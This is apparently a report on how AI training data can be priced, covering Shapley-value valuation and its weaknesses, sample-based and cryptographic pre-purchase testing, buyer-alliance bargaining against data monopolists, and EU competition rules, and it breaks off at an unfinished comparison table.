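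The fairshare price was compared with three alternatives: half that price, a random price below it, and a fixed price equal to 10 percent of the data's average worth. The fairshare price gave sellers the highest profits over time and the richer buyer the largest total gain. The poorer buyer did worse at first and benefited only in the long run. Under the fixed low price, so many sellers left that even the richer buyer ran short of data. These results follow largely from the assumption that underpaid sellers leave, so they are not independent evidence for that assumption.

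A separate test compared ways of scoring the examples. Buyers that used scores generally got better models than buyers that valued examples equally or at random, and a gradient method gave the best balance of cost and performance. To check that method, Zhang and colleagues trained the model for one step on each example and measured the actual change. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.54 for MathQA and 0.42 for PIQA, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The scores therefore helped buyers choose data, but a seller paid according to them could easily receive much more or less than its examples were worth.

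### What valuations cost, and how much they can shift

Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a model on every possible combination of sellers' data. With 30 sellers, that is about a billion training runs. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the number by sampling random orders in which sellers could join. Their procedure still takes about 1.3 million runs to estimate every seller's true value to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. That many runs may be feasible for simple forecasts but not for a large language model.

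If a monopolist has only one dataset on sale, the buyer can estimate what it is worth with two training runs, one with the data and one without. This is easier than valuing data from several sellers, because the buyer doesn't have to divide the payment among them. Even two full runs of a large model are expensive, so the buyer would probably test smaller models and extrapolate.

Valuing data still requires judgement, however much is spent on computing. Diehl and Wilson (2025) show in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that choices with no effect on the final model can change how much each contributor gets. For example, a regression with 100 variables has no unique solution when it has fewer than 100 records, but the Shapley formula requires a value for groups that small. An analyst could use a different method for these groups or count them as worthless, and either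 choice is defensible. One software package ignores groups of fewer than five records by default.

In the three-seller example, suppose the analyst decides that either kind of data alone is too little to train a usable model, and counts it as worth 0 instead of 40. The full model is still worth 100, but seller 1's payment rises from 53.3 to 66.7, and the other two sellers' payments fall to 16.7 each. Diehl and Wilson also found methods that need little computation to search defensible rules for one that favours chosen contributors. A marketplace that sells its own data alongside other people's could use such a method to pay itself more.

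Routine data preparation can also change the valuation results. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, removed some entries from nine datasets and dealt with the gaps in 12 common ways, such as filling in the average or deleting the affected column. The choice changed the ranking of records under all four valuation methods they tried. In one comparison, the correlation between two rankings was 0.32, where 1 means complete agreement.

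Naggita and LaChance also found that valuations can be too low for rare cases. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3 percent had run successfully, and two versions of the Shapley value gave lower scores to the failures. A buyer that wants to predict failures might need those records. They conclude that such scores may be unsuitable for setting market prices.

Both studies value individual records, and the total for a large dataset may be steadier because some of the errors cancel. But when millions of dollars depend on the result, the buyer and seller have reason to dispute even a small shift in it. If they want to tie the price to accuracy, they should therefore agree in the contract on the test questions, the training method, the preparation of the data and the dollars per point of accuracy, before either knows which choices would favour it.

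## How can a buyer learn what a dataset is worth before paying?

A seller can base a dataset's price on its value to the buyer only if someone measures that value before the sale. But a buyer that has fully tested the data no longer needs to pay for them, a problem known as Arrow's paradox. Researchers have tried to get around this by having the seller give away part of the data, lend samples for evaluation only, or take part in a joint computation that shows how useful the data are without revealing them.

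### Giving away part of the data

Chen, Li and Xu (2022), in *Selling Data To a Machine Learner*, model a monopolist that sells to one developer. The seller hasn't seen the developer's model and the developer hasn't seen the data, so neither knows how well the two will work together. The sale then goes as follows:

1. The seller gives the developer part of the dataset.
2. The developer trains a preliminary model on it.
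3. Both sides see how accurate this model is. The seller only needs the model's answers to a set of test questions, not the model itself.
4. Both revise their estimates of how accurate a model trained on the whole dataset would be.
5. The seller names a price for the rest of the data, and the developer accepts or refuses.

Economists call this costly signalling, because the seller pays for the information with data that the developer keeps. Write $u(r)$ for what a model with accuracy $r$ is worth to the developer. The most it will pay for the rest of the data is

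$$E[u(r_{\text{full}}) \mid r_{\text{sample}}] - u(r_{\text{sample}}).$$

A larger sample makes the estimate in the first term more precise, but it usually also increases the second term, the value that the seller can no longer charge for. Diminishing returns make this loss worse. For the imaginary newcomer whose 100 records were worth $500,000, the first ten alone were worth about $91,000.

#### When a sample pays

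A sample can raise the seller's revenue only if the result changes which customers the seller wants to serve. Suppose half of the possible customers are large developers and half are small ones, and the seller can't tell them apart. The data are equally likely to be ordinary or excellent. Here are two versions of what they might be worth:

| | Ordinary data | Excellent data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
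| Large developer, both versions | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Small developer, version A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Small developer, version B | 5 | 25 | 15 |

Without a sample, the seller does best by charging 60 in both versions. Only large developers buy at that price, so the seller earns 30 per customer on average.

Now suppose a sample reveals the quality exactly and is too small to be of any other use. In version A, the seller charges 20 for ordinary data, which everyone buys, and 100 for excellent data, which only large developers buy. Its average revenue rises to 35. In version B, it also charges 20 or 100, but it sells only to large developers either way, so it still earns 30. If the sample itself is worth 5 to every developer, revenue falls to 31.25 in version A and 27.5 in version B. Compared with offering no sample, the seller then still earns more in version A but earns less in version B.

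Chen and colleagues prove a general form of the result in version B. If a model's worth is the product of one number that depends on the developer and another that depends on the accuracy, the seller should give nothing away. This result covers every market in which each developer pays a fixed sum per point of accuracy, as in the simplest kind of demand-based pricing.

A seller is more likely to profit from sharing a sample when a poor model is almost worthless. A classifier trained on 5 percent of the data might be right only 30 percent of the time. That is too inaccurate for a company to use, but it still gives the buyer some information about the rest of the data. In another example, a model with 20 percent accuracy is worth about 30 percent as much as one with 80 percent accuracy, so the seller does best to share nothing.

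When records are interchangeable, a seller can find the best sample size by calculating expected revenue for each possible size. Choosing which of several different datasets to give away as a sample is much harder. Chen and colleagues prove that guaranteeing more than about 73 percent of the maximum revenue is NP-hard. Adding datasets to the sample one at a time can fail completely, because two datasets may reveal the quality together when neither does alone. But a seller that skips the sample and sells everything at one price always earns at least $1/k$ of the maximum, where $k$ is the number of types of developer, so it earns at least half when there are two types.

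The method also assumes both sides start with the same expectations. Even if their probabilities for each level of quality differ by no more than 5 percent, the seller can only guarantee that its loss won't exceed about 20 percent of the most any developer could gain from the data.

### Free samples from competing sellers

A licence can allow a buyer to examine samples but not to train on them, so that the seller loses nothing by showing them. Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, ask whether sellers would offer samples on these terms. In their model, a buyer wants to estimate a number, such as the average blood pressure in a city, and each seller's measurements are either precise or noisy:

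1. Each seller commits to a number of free samples, up to some maximum, before it knows how precise its data will be for the next buyer.
2. A buyer arrives. Each seller learns its own precision and its cost per record, then hands over the promised samples and reports a cost.
3. The buyer judges how noisy each seller's data are from how widely the samples vary. A single sample can't show this, so a seller offers either none or at least two.
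4. The buyer runs an auction that weighs expected noise against cost, and buys all its records from the winner.

Providing samples is risky for a seller, even when the buyer can use them only to evaluate the dataset. The seller will probably lose the sale if the samples turn out to be noisy. Precise samples make a sale more likely, but the buyer will order fewer records because it needs fewer to get a good estimate.

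A seller with no rivals would have only reasons to refuse to provide samples. In this model, the buyer orders data in proportion to the square root of the noise variance it expects. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Without samples, the buyer plans for the average variance, which is 5, and orders in proportion to its square root, 2.24. If samples revealed the standard deviation, the buyer would order in proportion to 1 or 3, which averages 2. Revealing the noise would therefore reduce the seller's average sales by about 11 percent, and there would be no competitor's customers to win in return.

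With enough competitors, the pressure to win the auction outweighs these risks. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that for any levels of noise and cost, there is a number of sellers above which the only stable outcome is for all of them to offer the maximum number of samples. But that number can be large. For any number of sellers, there are markets with a stable outcome in which nobody offers any samples, because noisy data are so much worse than precise data that no seller wants to risk exposure.

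In simulations with two to ten sellers, each offering at most five samples, the number offered depended on how many sellers there were and how much noise levels differed. With ten sellers, all of them offered five samples at every noise level tested, even when the standard deviation of noisy data was 300 times that of precise data. With only a few sellers and a large difference in noise, none offered any. In some markets between these extremes, every seller offered two. Some markets had two stable outcomes, one with no samples and one with two from each seller, so similar markets could end up with different numbers of samples.

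These results depend on random samples, but a real seller would want to show its best records. A buyer could prevent this by choosing the record numbers itself.

A marketplace that holds the data can also run tests for the buyer. *A Survey on Data Markets* describes a "Try Before You Buy" scheme by Azcoitia and Laoutaris. The marketplace reports the accuracy each dataset would give, and the buyer buys the most profitable ones first. In a better version, the marketplace tests each remaining dataset together with those the buyer already has, which would expose duplicates. But the sellers have to trust the marketplace with their files.

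### A joint computation on private data

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, propose a test that needs no trusted intermediary. It uses secure multi-party computation, a set of techniques for calculating a result from several parties' data without any of them seeing the others' data. Each party splits its numbers into random-looking pieces and distributes them. For example, 7 might become 52 and −45, and neither piece reveals anything alone. The parties' computers can add and multiply numbers in this form without putting them back together. The test has five steps:

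1. The seller publishes a hash of its dataset, a short code that serves as a fingerprint.
2. The seller splits its dataset into pieces, and the buyer does the same with its private test questions.
3. The computers recalculate the fingerprint from the pieces and stop if it doesn't match the published one.
4. They calculate a measure that both sides have agreed on, such as a model's accuracy on the buyer's questions.
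5. They reassemble only the result and show it to the buyer, the seller or both.

The method keeps both sides' data private and detects, with overwhelming probability, any attempt to alter the calculation or swap the dataset for a better one. Checking the whole fingerprint is slow, so Peng and colleagues also offer a version that checks $c$ randomly chosen blocks of data. If the seller has falsified a share $\alpha$ of the blocks, the chance of catching it is at least

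$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^c.$$

Checking 458 randomly chosen blocks gives a 99 percent chance of catching a seller that has changed 1 percent of its data, however large the dataset is.

A matching fingerprint shows that the seller used the data it had committed to, but not that those data are true. The method also doesn't stop a buyer from choosing misleading test questions to make the data look worse and lower the price. Peng and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

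They timed the method with three sellers, one buyer and 65,536 records:

| Test | With the full fingerprint check | With a random check |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the customers that appear in both sides' files | 44 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Measuring the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple model | 3.5 hours | About 4 seconds |

The random check in these runs had a 95 percent chance of catching a seller that had falsified 5 percent of its data. The logistic regression times leave out training, which can happen outside the joint computation. But if the seller trains the model on its own computers, the buyer needs some other assurance that the seller used the same data.

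Training inside the joint computation is far slower. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues calculated Shapley values for three sellers, which takes several training runs. With 65,536 records, this took 7.6 hours for a small neural network and almost 35 hours for a decision tree. Training a large language model this way is probably not feasible.

#### Testing before or after the seller sets the price

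If both sides see the result before the seller sets its price, the price can reflect what the data are worth. Peng and colleagues prove that the seller then earns more when the data turn out better than expected. When they turn out worse, the price falls and the buyer is better off, given some assumptions about how values vary between buyers. The buyer never pays more than the data are worth to it.

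If the seller sets the price before the buyer tests the data, the result only affects whether the buyer accepts. In one example, the data's usefulness is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 6, each unit of usefulness is worth 2 to the buyer, and the price is 6. An untested dataset is worth 8 on average, so the buyer accepts, but it loses 2 if the usefulness is 2. With a test, it would refuse in that case. The test raises the buyer's average gain from 2 to 2.25. The seller's average revenue falls from 6 to 4.5 because it sells only three quarters of the time.

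The proof that buyers benefit from a test after the seller sets the price assumes that the price stays the same, but a monopolist that knows the buyer will run a test can choose a different price.

### Who gains when the seller has no rival?

Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20 to the only buyer, and the seller knows these odds. Copying costs nothing, and the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

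| Who learns the value before the offer | Price | Chance of a sale | Seller's average revenue | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| Both | 100 or 20 | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| Only the buyer | 100 | 50% | 50 | 0 |

If only the buyer learns the value, the seller could charge 20 and always make a sale, but it earns more by charging 100 and selling half the time. A buyer who values the data at 100 pays the full 100, and one who values it at 20 doesn't buy. The buyer's private knowledge therefore reduces the seller's average revenue by 10 and gains the buyer nothing.

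If both sides see the result of a test, the buyer no longer risks paying 60 for data worth 20, but also loses the equal chance of paying 60 for data worth 100. On average, the buyer is no better off.

A monopolist may still want such a test, because it can prevent waste. Suppose the buyer would have to spend 30 on cleaning the data and training on them. It would then pay at most 30 for an untested dataset. If a test shows both sides the value, the buyer skips the poor data and the seller charges 70 for the good data, which brings in 35 on average. Avoiding work on poor data creates 5 of extra value, all of which goes to the seller. Even without these costs, the seller would gain from a test if the buyer were a small company that couldn't survive a bad purchase and so would pay much less than 60 for untested data.

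#### When private knowledge helps the buyer

A buyer gains from private knowledge if the seller prefers a low price that always leads to a sale. If the data are worth 100 or 60 instead of 100 or 20, charging 100 brings in 50 on average and charging 60 brings in 60. The seller therefore charges 60, and the buyer gains 40 half the time. Without that knowledge, the buyer would have faced a price of 80 and gained nothing on average. More generally, if the data are worth $H$ with probability $q$ and $L$ otherwise, the seller charges $L$ whenever

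$$L > qH,$$

and the buyer's average gain is then $q(H - L)$.

Private testing also helps the buyer in the example where usefulness is between 2 and 6. A monopolist would charge an uninformed buyer 8, the full average value. If the buyer could test the data privately, the seller's best price would be 6, and the buyer would keep 2.25 of the value on average.

A less accurate test can be better for the buyer than a perfect one. In the earlier example, where the data are worth 100 or 20, suppose a test recognises 70 percent of good datasets and never approves a poor one. Data that fail might still be good, so they are worth about 38 on average. The seller can charge 38 and always make a sale, or charge 100 and sell 35 percent of the time, which brings in 35 on average. It charges 38, and the buyer gains about 22 on average. If the test recognised 80 percent of good datasets, charging 100 would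 bring in 40 on average, but data that failed would be worth only 33, so the seller could charge no more than that and always make a sale. It would therefore charge 100, and the buyer would gain nothing.

Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-optimal learning and monopoly pricing*, derive the best test for a buyer in this position. The test gives many grades instead of a pass or fail, and it spreads the buyer's estimates of the dataset's value so that the seller earns the same at every price in a wide range. The seller then has no reason to charge more than the lowest price in the range, at which the buyer always buys. In the example, that price is about 25 and the dataset is worth 60 on average, so the buyer gains about 35 on average.

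This works only if the seller knows that the buyer hasn't run a more accurate test. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) studies a buyer who privately chooses a test and pays for it. As the cost of testing falls toward zero, the outcome approaches the one that is worst for both buyer and seller among those possible when testing is free. A buyer therefore can't count on cheap private tests to bring the price down.

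A buyer may do better if the seller doesn't know how the buyer learns what the dataset is worth. *Informational Robustness in Intertemporal Pricing* (Libgober and Mu, 2020) considers a monopolist that sets its prices to guard against the buyer learning over time in whatever way is worst for the monopolist. Its best plan is a constant price, lower than the one it would charge a buyer that knew its own value from the start.

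The joint computation could make a limited test credible, because it reveals only the result that both sides agreed on. But the seller has to take part, and a monopolist that can sell untested data for 60 would agree to a test that lowers the price to 38 only if the buyer could credibly refuse to buy untested data.

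## Does joint bargaining protect buyers from a data monopolist?

A developer that refuses to buy from a monopolist gives up everything the data would have earned it, while the seller loses only one of several customers. If the buyers negotiated as a group and refused, the seller would lose all of them at once. *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (Bing Mi, Zhengwang Han and Kongyang Chen, February 2025) builds a pricing method on this idea and concludes that the method corrects the imbalance that data monopolies cause. The method adapts the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 theory of bargaining.

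### Bargaining by alternating offers

In Rubinstein's model, a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price until one accepts the other's offer. Both lose from delay, but the more patient bargainer, meaning the one with the higher discount factor, loses less.

Write $r_s$ for the seller's reserve price, $r_b$ for the most the buyer will pay, and $\delta_s$ and $\delta_b$ for their discount factors. The two sides are dividing a gain of $r_b - r_s$. Let $x$ be the share that the seller gets when it makes the offer, and $y$ the share that the buyer leaves it when the buyer makes the offer. Each side offers just enough to make the other accept now instead of waiting a round, so

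$$y = \delta_s x, \qquad 1 - x = \delta_b(1 - y).$$

If the seller goes first, the solution is

$$\text{seller's share} = \frac{1-\delta_b}{1-\delta_s\delta_b}, \qquad \text{buyer's share} = \frac{\delta_b(1-\delta_s)}{1-\delta_s\delta_b}.$$

Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) prove in *Modeling Bargaining* that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. The two sides agree in the first round, and the possibility of delay affects only the price.

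Suppose the reserve price is 300, the buyer's limit is 900 and the seller's discount factor is 0.9. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.5, the price is about 845 and the buyer keeps about 55. If the buyer refused, it could get the seller to accept 791 in the next round and keep 109, but the delay halves the value of that gain to about 55. If the buyer's discount factor is also 0.9, the price falls to about 616.

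Having a substitute for the dataset may not help the buyer. In the second case, the buyer gains 284 from the deal. A substitute that would leave it with a gain of 200 doesn't change the price, because the seller knows the buyer would still prefer the deal. A substitute that would leave it with 400 lowers the price to 500.

The right to make a counter-offer matters even more. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if only one side can make offers, that side takes the entire gain, however impatient it is. If a monopolist knows that a buyer will pay at most 900, it can post that price, ignore every reply and get 900. An alliance might help its members simply by being important enough as a customer that the monopolist has to consider its counter-offers.

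Real bargainers don't follow the formula exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave the two sides unequal discount factors and found that learning and a tendency to refuse unfair offers also affected the outcome.

### How the buyers' alliance works

Mi and colleagues claim to be the first to study seller monopolies in markets with many buyers and sellers. Agarwal and colleagues designed a marketplace for many buyers and sellers in 2019 but did not ask what happens when one seller holds an entire category of data. Suppose developers want programs that sort online posts by topic, and one seller has all the posts about space. If that seller charges a lot and only a few buyers need those posts, a joint purchase may collapse, and the other buyers lose data they wanted too.

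To prevent this, a trading platform groups the buyers into an alliance, which bargains with each seller in turn:

1. The platform calculates the Shapley value of each seller's data for each buyer's model, using test questions that match the buyer's task. This is the data's utility to that buyer.
2. It scores each dataset for accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness.
3. It combines utility and quality into an index of how satisfied each buyer would be with each dataset.
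4. It divides each buyer's budget among the sellers in proportion to utility, and adds up the amounts to get the alliance's limit for each seller.
5. It uses the satisfaction index to work out how patient the alliance is.
6. The alliance and the seller bargain, with the seller making the first offer.

Each quality score is 1.2, 1, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. A dataset gets 1 for accuracy if at least 80 percent of it is valid, 0.6 if at least 60 percent is valid, and 0.4 if less than 40 percent is valid but the dataset still has some use. The rules give no accuracy score for a dataset that is 50 percent valid.

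With $u$ for utility, the satisfaction index is

$$I = 0.42u + 0.27q_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.16q_{\text{consistency}} + 0.10q_{\text{completeness}} + 0.05q_{\text{timeliness}},$$

or zero if the data have no utility. A dataset with a utility of 0.4, scores of 1 for accuracy and consistency, 0.6 for completeness and 0.4 for timeliness gets an index of 0.68. The weights come from ranking the five factors by importance and converting the ranks into numbers with a fixed formula. Mi and colleagues assume the ranking, as if they had surveyed buyers.

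Under the budget rule, if a buyer has 900 to spend and gets twice as much utility from seller 1 as from each of three others, it sets aside 360 for seller 1 and 180 for each of the rest. Because the Shapley value is higher for exclusive data, a category monopolist tends to get a larger share of the budget of any buyer that needs its category.

The seller states a price that covers its costs and the smallest profit it needs. The platform multiplies that price by the dataset's quality score to get the reserve price $r_s$. For a dataset with the lowest scores, the reserve price is a fifth of the stated price, which might not cover the seller's costs.

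#### The price formula

The alliance doesn't know the seller's reserve price. It believes with probability $p_1$ that the seller will hold out for a high price, and otherwise expects to pay only $(1+\alpha)r_s$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest profit margin that the seller has accepted in the past. After a refusal, the alliance revises the probability to $p_2$. The resulting price is

$$P = r_s + \frac{(1-\delta_b)r_b + \bigl[\alpha(p_1-1) + \delta_b\bigl(1-\alpha(p_2-1)\bigr) - 1\bigr]r_s}{p_1 - \delta_s\delta_b}.$$

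The published formula has $r_b$ in place of the last $r_s$ here, but the equation before it shows that $r_s$ is correct. With that correction, the formula gives Rubinstein's price when $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 1. The study also misprints Rubinstein's original shares. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the printed version would give one side 91 percent of the gain and the other 82 percent, which add up to more than the whole gain.

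### What the simulations found

Mi and colleagues tested the method on ten topics from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of about 20,000 online posts. Four sellers held the posts, and four buyers wanted to train simple classifiers on them. The researchers divided the posts among the sellers in three ways, two of which gave seller 1 every post on one topic.

They also tested two patterns of demand. Under varied demand, one buyer wanted only the topic that seller 1 could monopolise, one wanted everything, one wanted everything except that topic, and one wanted three topics including it. Under uniform demand, all four wanted everything. The table shows how far each price rose above the seller's reserve price. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows the share of their combined budgets that the buyers spent.

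| What seller 1 holds | Demand | Seller 1's gain | Other sellers' gains | Share of budgets spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole topic, and 30% of all posts in total | Varied | 1,132 | 48, 63, 66 | 74% |
| One whole topic, and 30% of all posts in total | Uniform | 584 | 331, 502, 385 | 89% |
| One whole topic and nothing else | Varied | 296 | 183, 220, 226 | 73% |
| One whole topic and nothing else | Uniform | 25 | 373, 369, 366 | 80% |
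| A quarter of every topic, like the other sellers | Varied | 218 | 231, 430, 521 | 80% |
| A quarter of every topic, like the other sellers | Uniform | 333 | 340, 329, 401 | 80% |

In the first row, seller 1 gained 1,131.50 over its reserve price, while seller 2, which held the same number of posts, gained 47.62. Seller 1 charged about four times its reserve price and received 86 percent of the sellers' total gains.

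A monopoly was worth far less to a seller with no other topics to sell. When every buyer wanted all ten topics, the seller with only the monopolised topic gained the least, because one topic adds little to a model that must recognise ten. This result depends on how the buyer measures success. If one of the ten categories were a dangerous disease, a model that missed every case of it could be useless to a hospital, even if it sorted the other nine perfectly. The utility score would reflect this only if the hospital's test gave those errors more weight.

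Mi and colleagues suggest that a seller in this position raise its reserve price or add more categories. The first suggestion shows that the method does little to restrain a monopolist. In the standard model, with both discount factors at 0.9, a seller can raise the price from 616 to 663 by reporting a reserve price of 400 instead of 300. The platform adjusts the reported reserve price for quality, but the method doesn't include a check of the seller's costs.

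### Did the alliance protect the buyers?

The simulations can't show that joint bargaining protected the four buyers, because they bargained as an alliance in every run and never negotiated separately for the same data. Mi and colleagues also criticise methods that price data by a single factor, such as quality, but they did not run one for comparison.

The shares of budgets spent don't show whether the alliance restrained the monopolist either, because they differed in opposite directions under the two kinds of demand. Under varied demand, buyers spent 74 percent of their budgets when there was the first kind of monopoly and 80 percent when there was none. Under uniform demand, they spent 89 percent with the monopoly and 80 percent without it. Each division of the posts had its own random budgets and reserve prices, and the quality scores and the sellers' patience were random too. This randomness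 can affect the results as much as a monopoly does. In the fifth row of the table, where every seller held the same amount of every topic, one still gained more than twice as much as another.

The buyer that wanted only the monopolised topic spent 96 percent of its budget in the first row and 65 percent in the third. The buyer that didn't want that topic spent 59 percent and 93 percent in the same rows. The method gives no reason to expect a buyer with no alternative to do well.

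Exclusivity raises the price in two ways. It increases the share of the budget that buyers set aside for the monopolist, and it makes them more satisfied with the data, which the method treats as impatience. A buyer's discount factor is

$$\delta_b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{kI}},$$

where $k$ is 7, 10, 15 or 20. With a satisfaction index of 0.5 and $k = 7$, the factor is about 0.03, so a gain of 100 one round later is worth only 3 today. In the standard model, a buyer this impatient pays 898 out of its limit of 900. The formula can't produce a patient buyer at all, since even a dataset with the lowest quality scores gives a factor of at most 0.31. The platform can raise the factor by giving the alliance more information, but can't quite double it.

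A company can want data very much and still be patient, for example if it won't start training for another year.

The price formula can even set a price above the buyers' limit. It gives a price of 952, for example, when the reserve price is 300, the limit is 900, the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.03, $\alpha = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ (the value in the simulations) and $p_2 = 0.5$. Restoring a factor of $p_2$ that the derivation drops from the denominator lowers the price only to 942. The price exceeds the limit because the alliance still assumes it has a 10 percent chance of paying 450 after the seller has named a higher price.

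The alliance's discount factor is the average of its members' discount factors, weighted by budget, so the method does not make the alliance a stronger bargainer than its members. Four identical buyers, for example, are as patient together as each is alone.

### Does size alone lower the price?

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith proposed in 1952 that large buyers can get lower prices from powerful sellers, an effect he called countervailing power. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) tested this with the prices that American drugstores paid for antibiotics in the early 1990s. Large chains got no discount over independent drugstores on patented antibiotics, which had only one supplier. For antibiotics whose patents had expired, the chains paid at most 2 percent less.

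Hospitals paid substantially less than drugstores. A drugstore has to stock what doctors prescribe, but a hospital can tell its own doctors to use a competing drug. Ellison and Snyder conclude that purchasing alliances won't gain much from size unless they are willing to switch products. They cite a similar finding by Britain's Competition Commission that large grocers got discounts on store-brand goods, which several suppliers could make, but not on suppliers' own brands.

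Marginal cost is another reason to doubt that buyer size matters for data. Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007), in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, had volunteers bargain over an imaginary good. One seller faced two small buyers, who wanted one unit each, and a large buyer, who wanted two. In one version, the four units cost the seller 0, 5, 15 and 60 to make. If the others are sure to buy, a small buyer's order adds the most expensive unit, so its bid has to cover 60. The large buyer's order adds the last two units, which cost 37.5 on average, so it can bid less per unit.

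If every unit costs 20, a large order costs the seller as much per unit as a small one, so theory predicts no discount. The experimental results matched this prediction. Over 60 rounds, large buyers bid 12 percent less per unit than small buyers when costs rose, and virtually the same when costs were constant or falling. Copies of a finished dataset all cost the same small amount to deliver, so an alliance of ten developers saves the seller nothing per copy.

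Buyers may also get much of the benefit of bargaining without an alliance. Myatt and Rasmusen (2011) point out that a monopolist that charges each buyer a different price usually has to negotiate, and so can't expect to take the whole gain. If the seller splits each buyer's value equally with that buyer, the five buyers in the earlier example pay 50, 35, 20, 10 and 5. The seller collects 120, less than the 140 it gets from a posted price of 70. All five buyers get the data, and together they keep 120 instead of 30. An alliance that split the total value of 240 equally with the seller would also pay 120, so it helps buyers only if the seller would otherwise have refused to negotiate with them individually.

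### What could make an alliance work

An alliance might get a lower price if the seller believes that it would walk away. In an experiment reported in *Buyer Concentration as a Source of Countervailing Power* (Engle-Warnick and Ruffle, 2006), a monopolist posted a price in each of 30 rounds, and buyers decided how much to buy. The buyers couldn't communicate or make counter-offers, but monopolists still charged significantly less when they faced two buyers than when they faced four. Further runs in which sellers didn't know the number of buyers suggested that sellers with few customers set lower prices out of caution, because they would lose so many sales each time a buyer refused. It seems less likely that prices were lower because pairs of buyers refused more often.

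This could apply even more strongly to data. A factory that loses an order saves the cost of making the goods, but a data seller saves almost nothing, so losing a 10 million dollar licence reduces its profit by nearly 10 million. A small company that depends on selling one dataset might accept a low offer rather than risk a year without revenue. The drugstore evidence suggests the effect is much weaker when the alliance is only one of many customers.

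A shared licence could also help buyers by funding data that would otherwise not exist. In the five-buyer example, no single price could recover a cost of 150, but an alliance could cover it by charging each member 62.5 percent of what the data are worth to that member. The members would pay 62.5, 43.75, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, and all of them would be better off than without the data. A seller with no rival would try to get more than 150, but the buyers as a group would still gain at any total below 240, the data's full worth to them.

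An alliance probably helps buyers most by letting them share the cost of a replacement dataset. In the earlier example, the seller collects 60 million dollars from ten developers because each would otherwise spend 6 million on its own replacement. If they act together, they need only one replacement, so the seller can charge the whole group no more than 6 million, or 600,000 dollars each.

This threat is least useful against the strongest monopolists, such as owners of past patient records, because no one can make their data again.

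### What could break it

Members have a reason to understate what the data are worth to them. In the shared licence, the third buyer values the dataset at 40 and should pay 25. If it claims a value of 10 and the others are honest, it pays only about 7 and still gets the data. If every member understates its value, the group may seem unable to afford a dataset that is worth far more than it costs. The alliance could exclude members that contribute too little, but that would leave out buyers who could use the data at no extra cost.

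A buyer can also stay outside and let the alliance pay. Raskovich (2003), in *Pivotal Buyers and Bargaining Position*, shows that being large can therefore be a disadvantage when a product has high fixed costs. Suppose the two largest of the five buyers form an alliance, and the other three agree to pay only 30 in total towards the 150. The seller will not make the dataset unless the alliance covers the remaining 120. The alliance values the data at 170, so it would rather pay than go without. The buyer that values the dataset at 10 can bargain harder, because the seller knows the project will go ahead without that buyer. The disadvantage of being large disappears once a dataset exists and its cost is sunk.

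Buyers' joint threat to walk away is weaker when they need different data. In the simulated market, the buyer that didn't want the monopolised topic could refuse it without losing anything, but had no reason to delay its own purchases to help the others. The buyer that wanted only that topic would have benefited most from a lower price, but it would also have been hurt most by a boycott.

If the buyers compete with each other, the seller can split their alliance. In the earlier example of two competing firms, the pair would pay at most 80 for a joint licence, but either would pay up to 100 to be the only one with the data. The seller can therefore offer one of them an exclusive licence for 90. An alliance of firms in different industries would probably be more stable.

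#### Competition law

In the European Union, whether joint bargaining is legal depends largely on how openly the buyers do it. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (2023) distinguishes an alliance that negotiates jointly with a supplier from a buyer cartel, whose members negotiate separately but coordinate what they do. Buyers may also form a cartel if they share commercially sensitive information outside a genuine joint purchasing agreement. It may therefore be risky for members to show each other their budgets, though they might give them to a platform in confidence.

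According to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, an alliance is unlikely to raise concerns if its members' combined share is at most 15 percent in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. OpenAI alone was the buyer in a third of the public data deals that Jia and colleagues listed. The number of deals isn't the same as market share, but an alliance of the largest developers would almost certainly exceed 15 percent. It could still be lawful, but it would need closer legal scrutiny. A group of start-ups could stay well below 15 percent, but losing their business might not matter much to a seller.

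Skadden's *EU Adopts Revised Technology Licensing Rules* (2026) notes that the European Commission's revised rules, which took effect on 1 May 2026, give guidance on licensing negotiation groups for the first time. In these groups, companies that use the same technology negotiate its licence terms together. The law firm Ashurst reports that the Commission had proposed a safe harbour for such groups but did not adopt it, so they have no automatic protection. According to a Commission announcement reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the Commission will assess licences for legally protected databases by the same principles as technology licences. A group of data buyers might therefore cite the guidance on negotiation groups, although it addresses users of technology.

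Some competition experts oppose joint bargaining altogether. The American Antitrust Institute's *Countervailing Power* (2020) argues that if buyers combine to resist powerful sellers, both sides have an interest in excluding rivals and charging consumers more. In a data market, a monopolist and an alliance of established developers could agree to keep a dataset from newcomers and share the extra profit. The alliance's members would pay less for their data, but start-ups would have no access to the dataset, and the developers' customers could pay more.

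## How do the three kinds of price compare for a buyer?

The table compares the three prices for the same five buyers, who value the dataset at 100, 70, 40, 20 and 10. The dataset again costs 100 to make and nothing to copy. The quality-based price is the cost-based price multiplied by a quality score of 1.1, which means an auditor rated the data above average.

| Pricing rule | Buyers served | Revenue | Buyer surplus | Value lost |
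|---|---|---|---|---|
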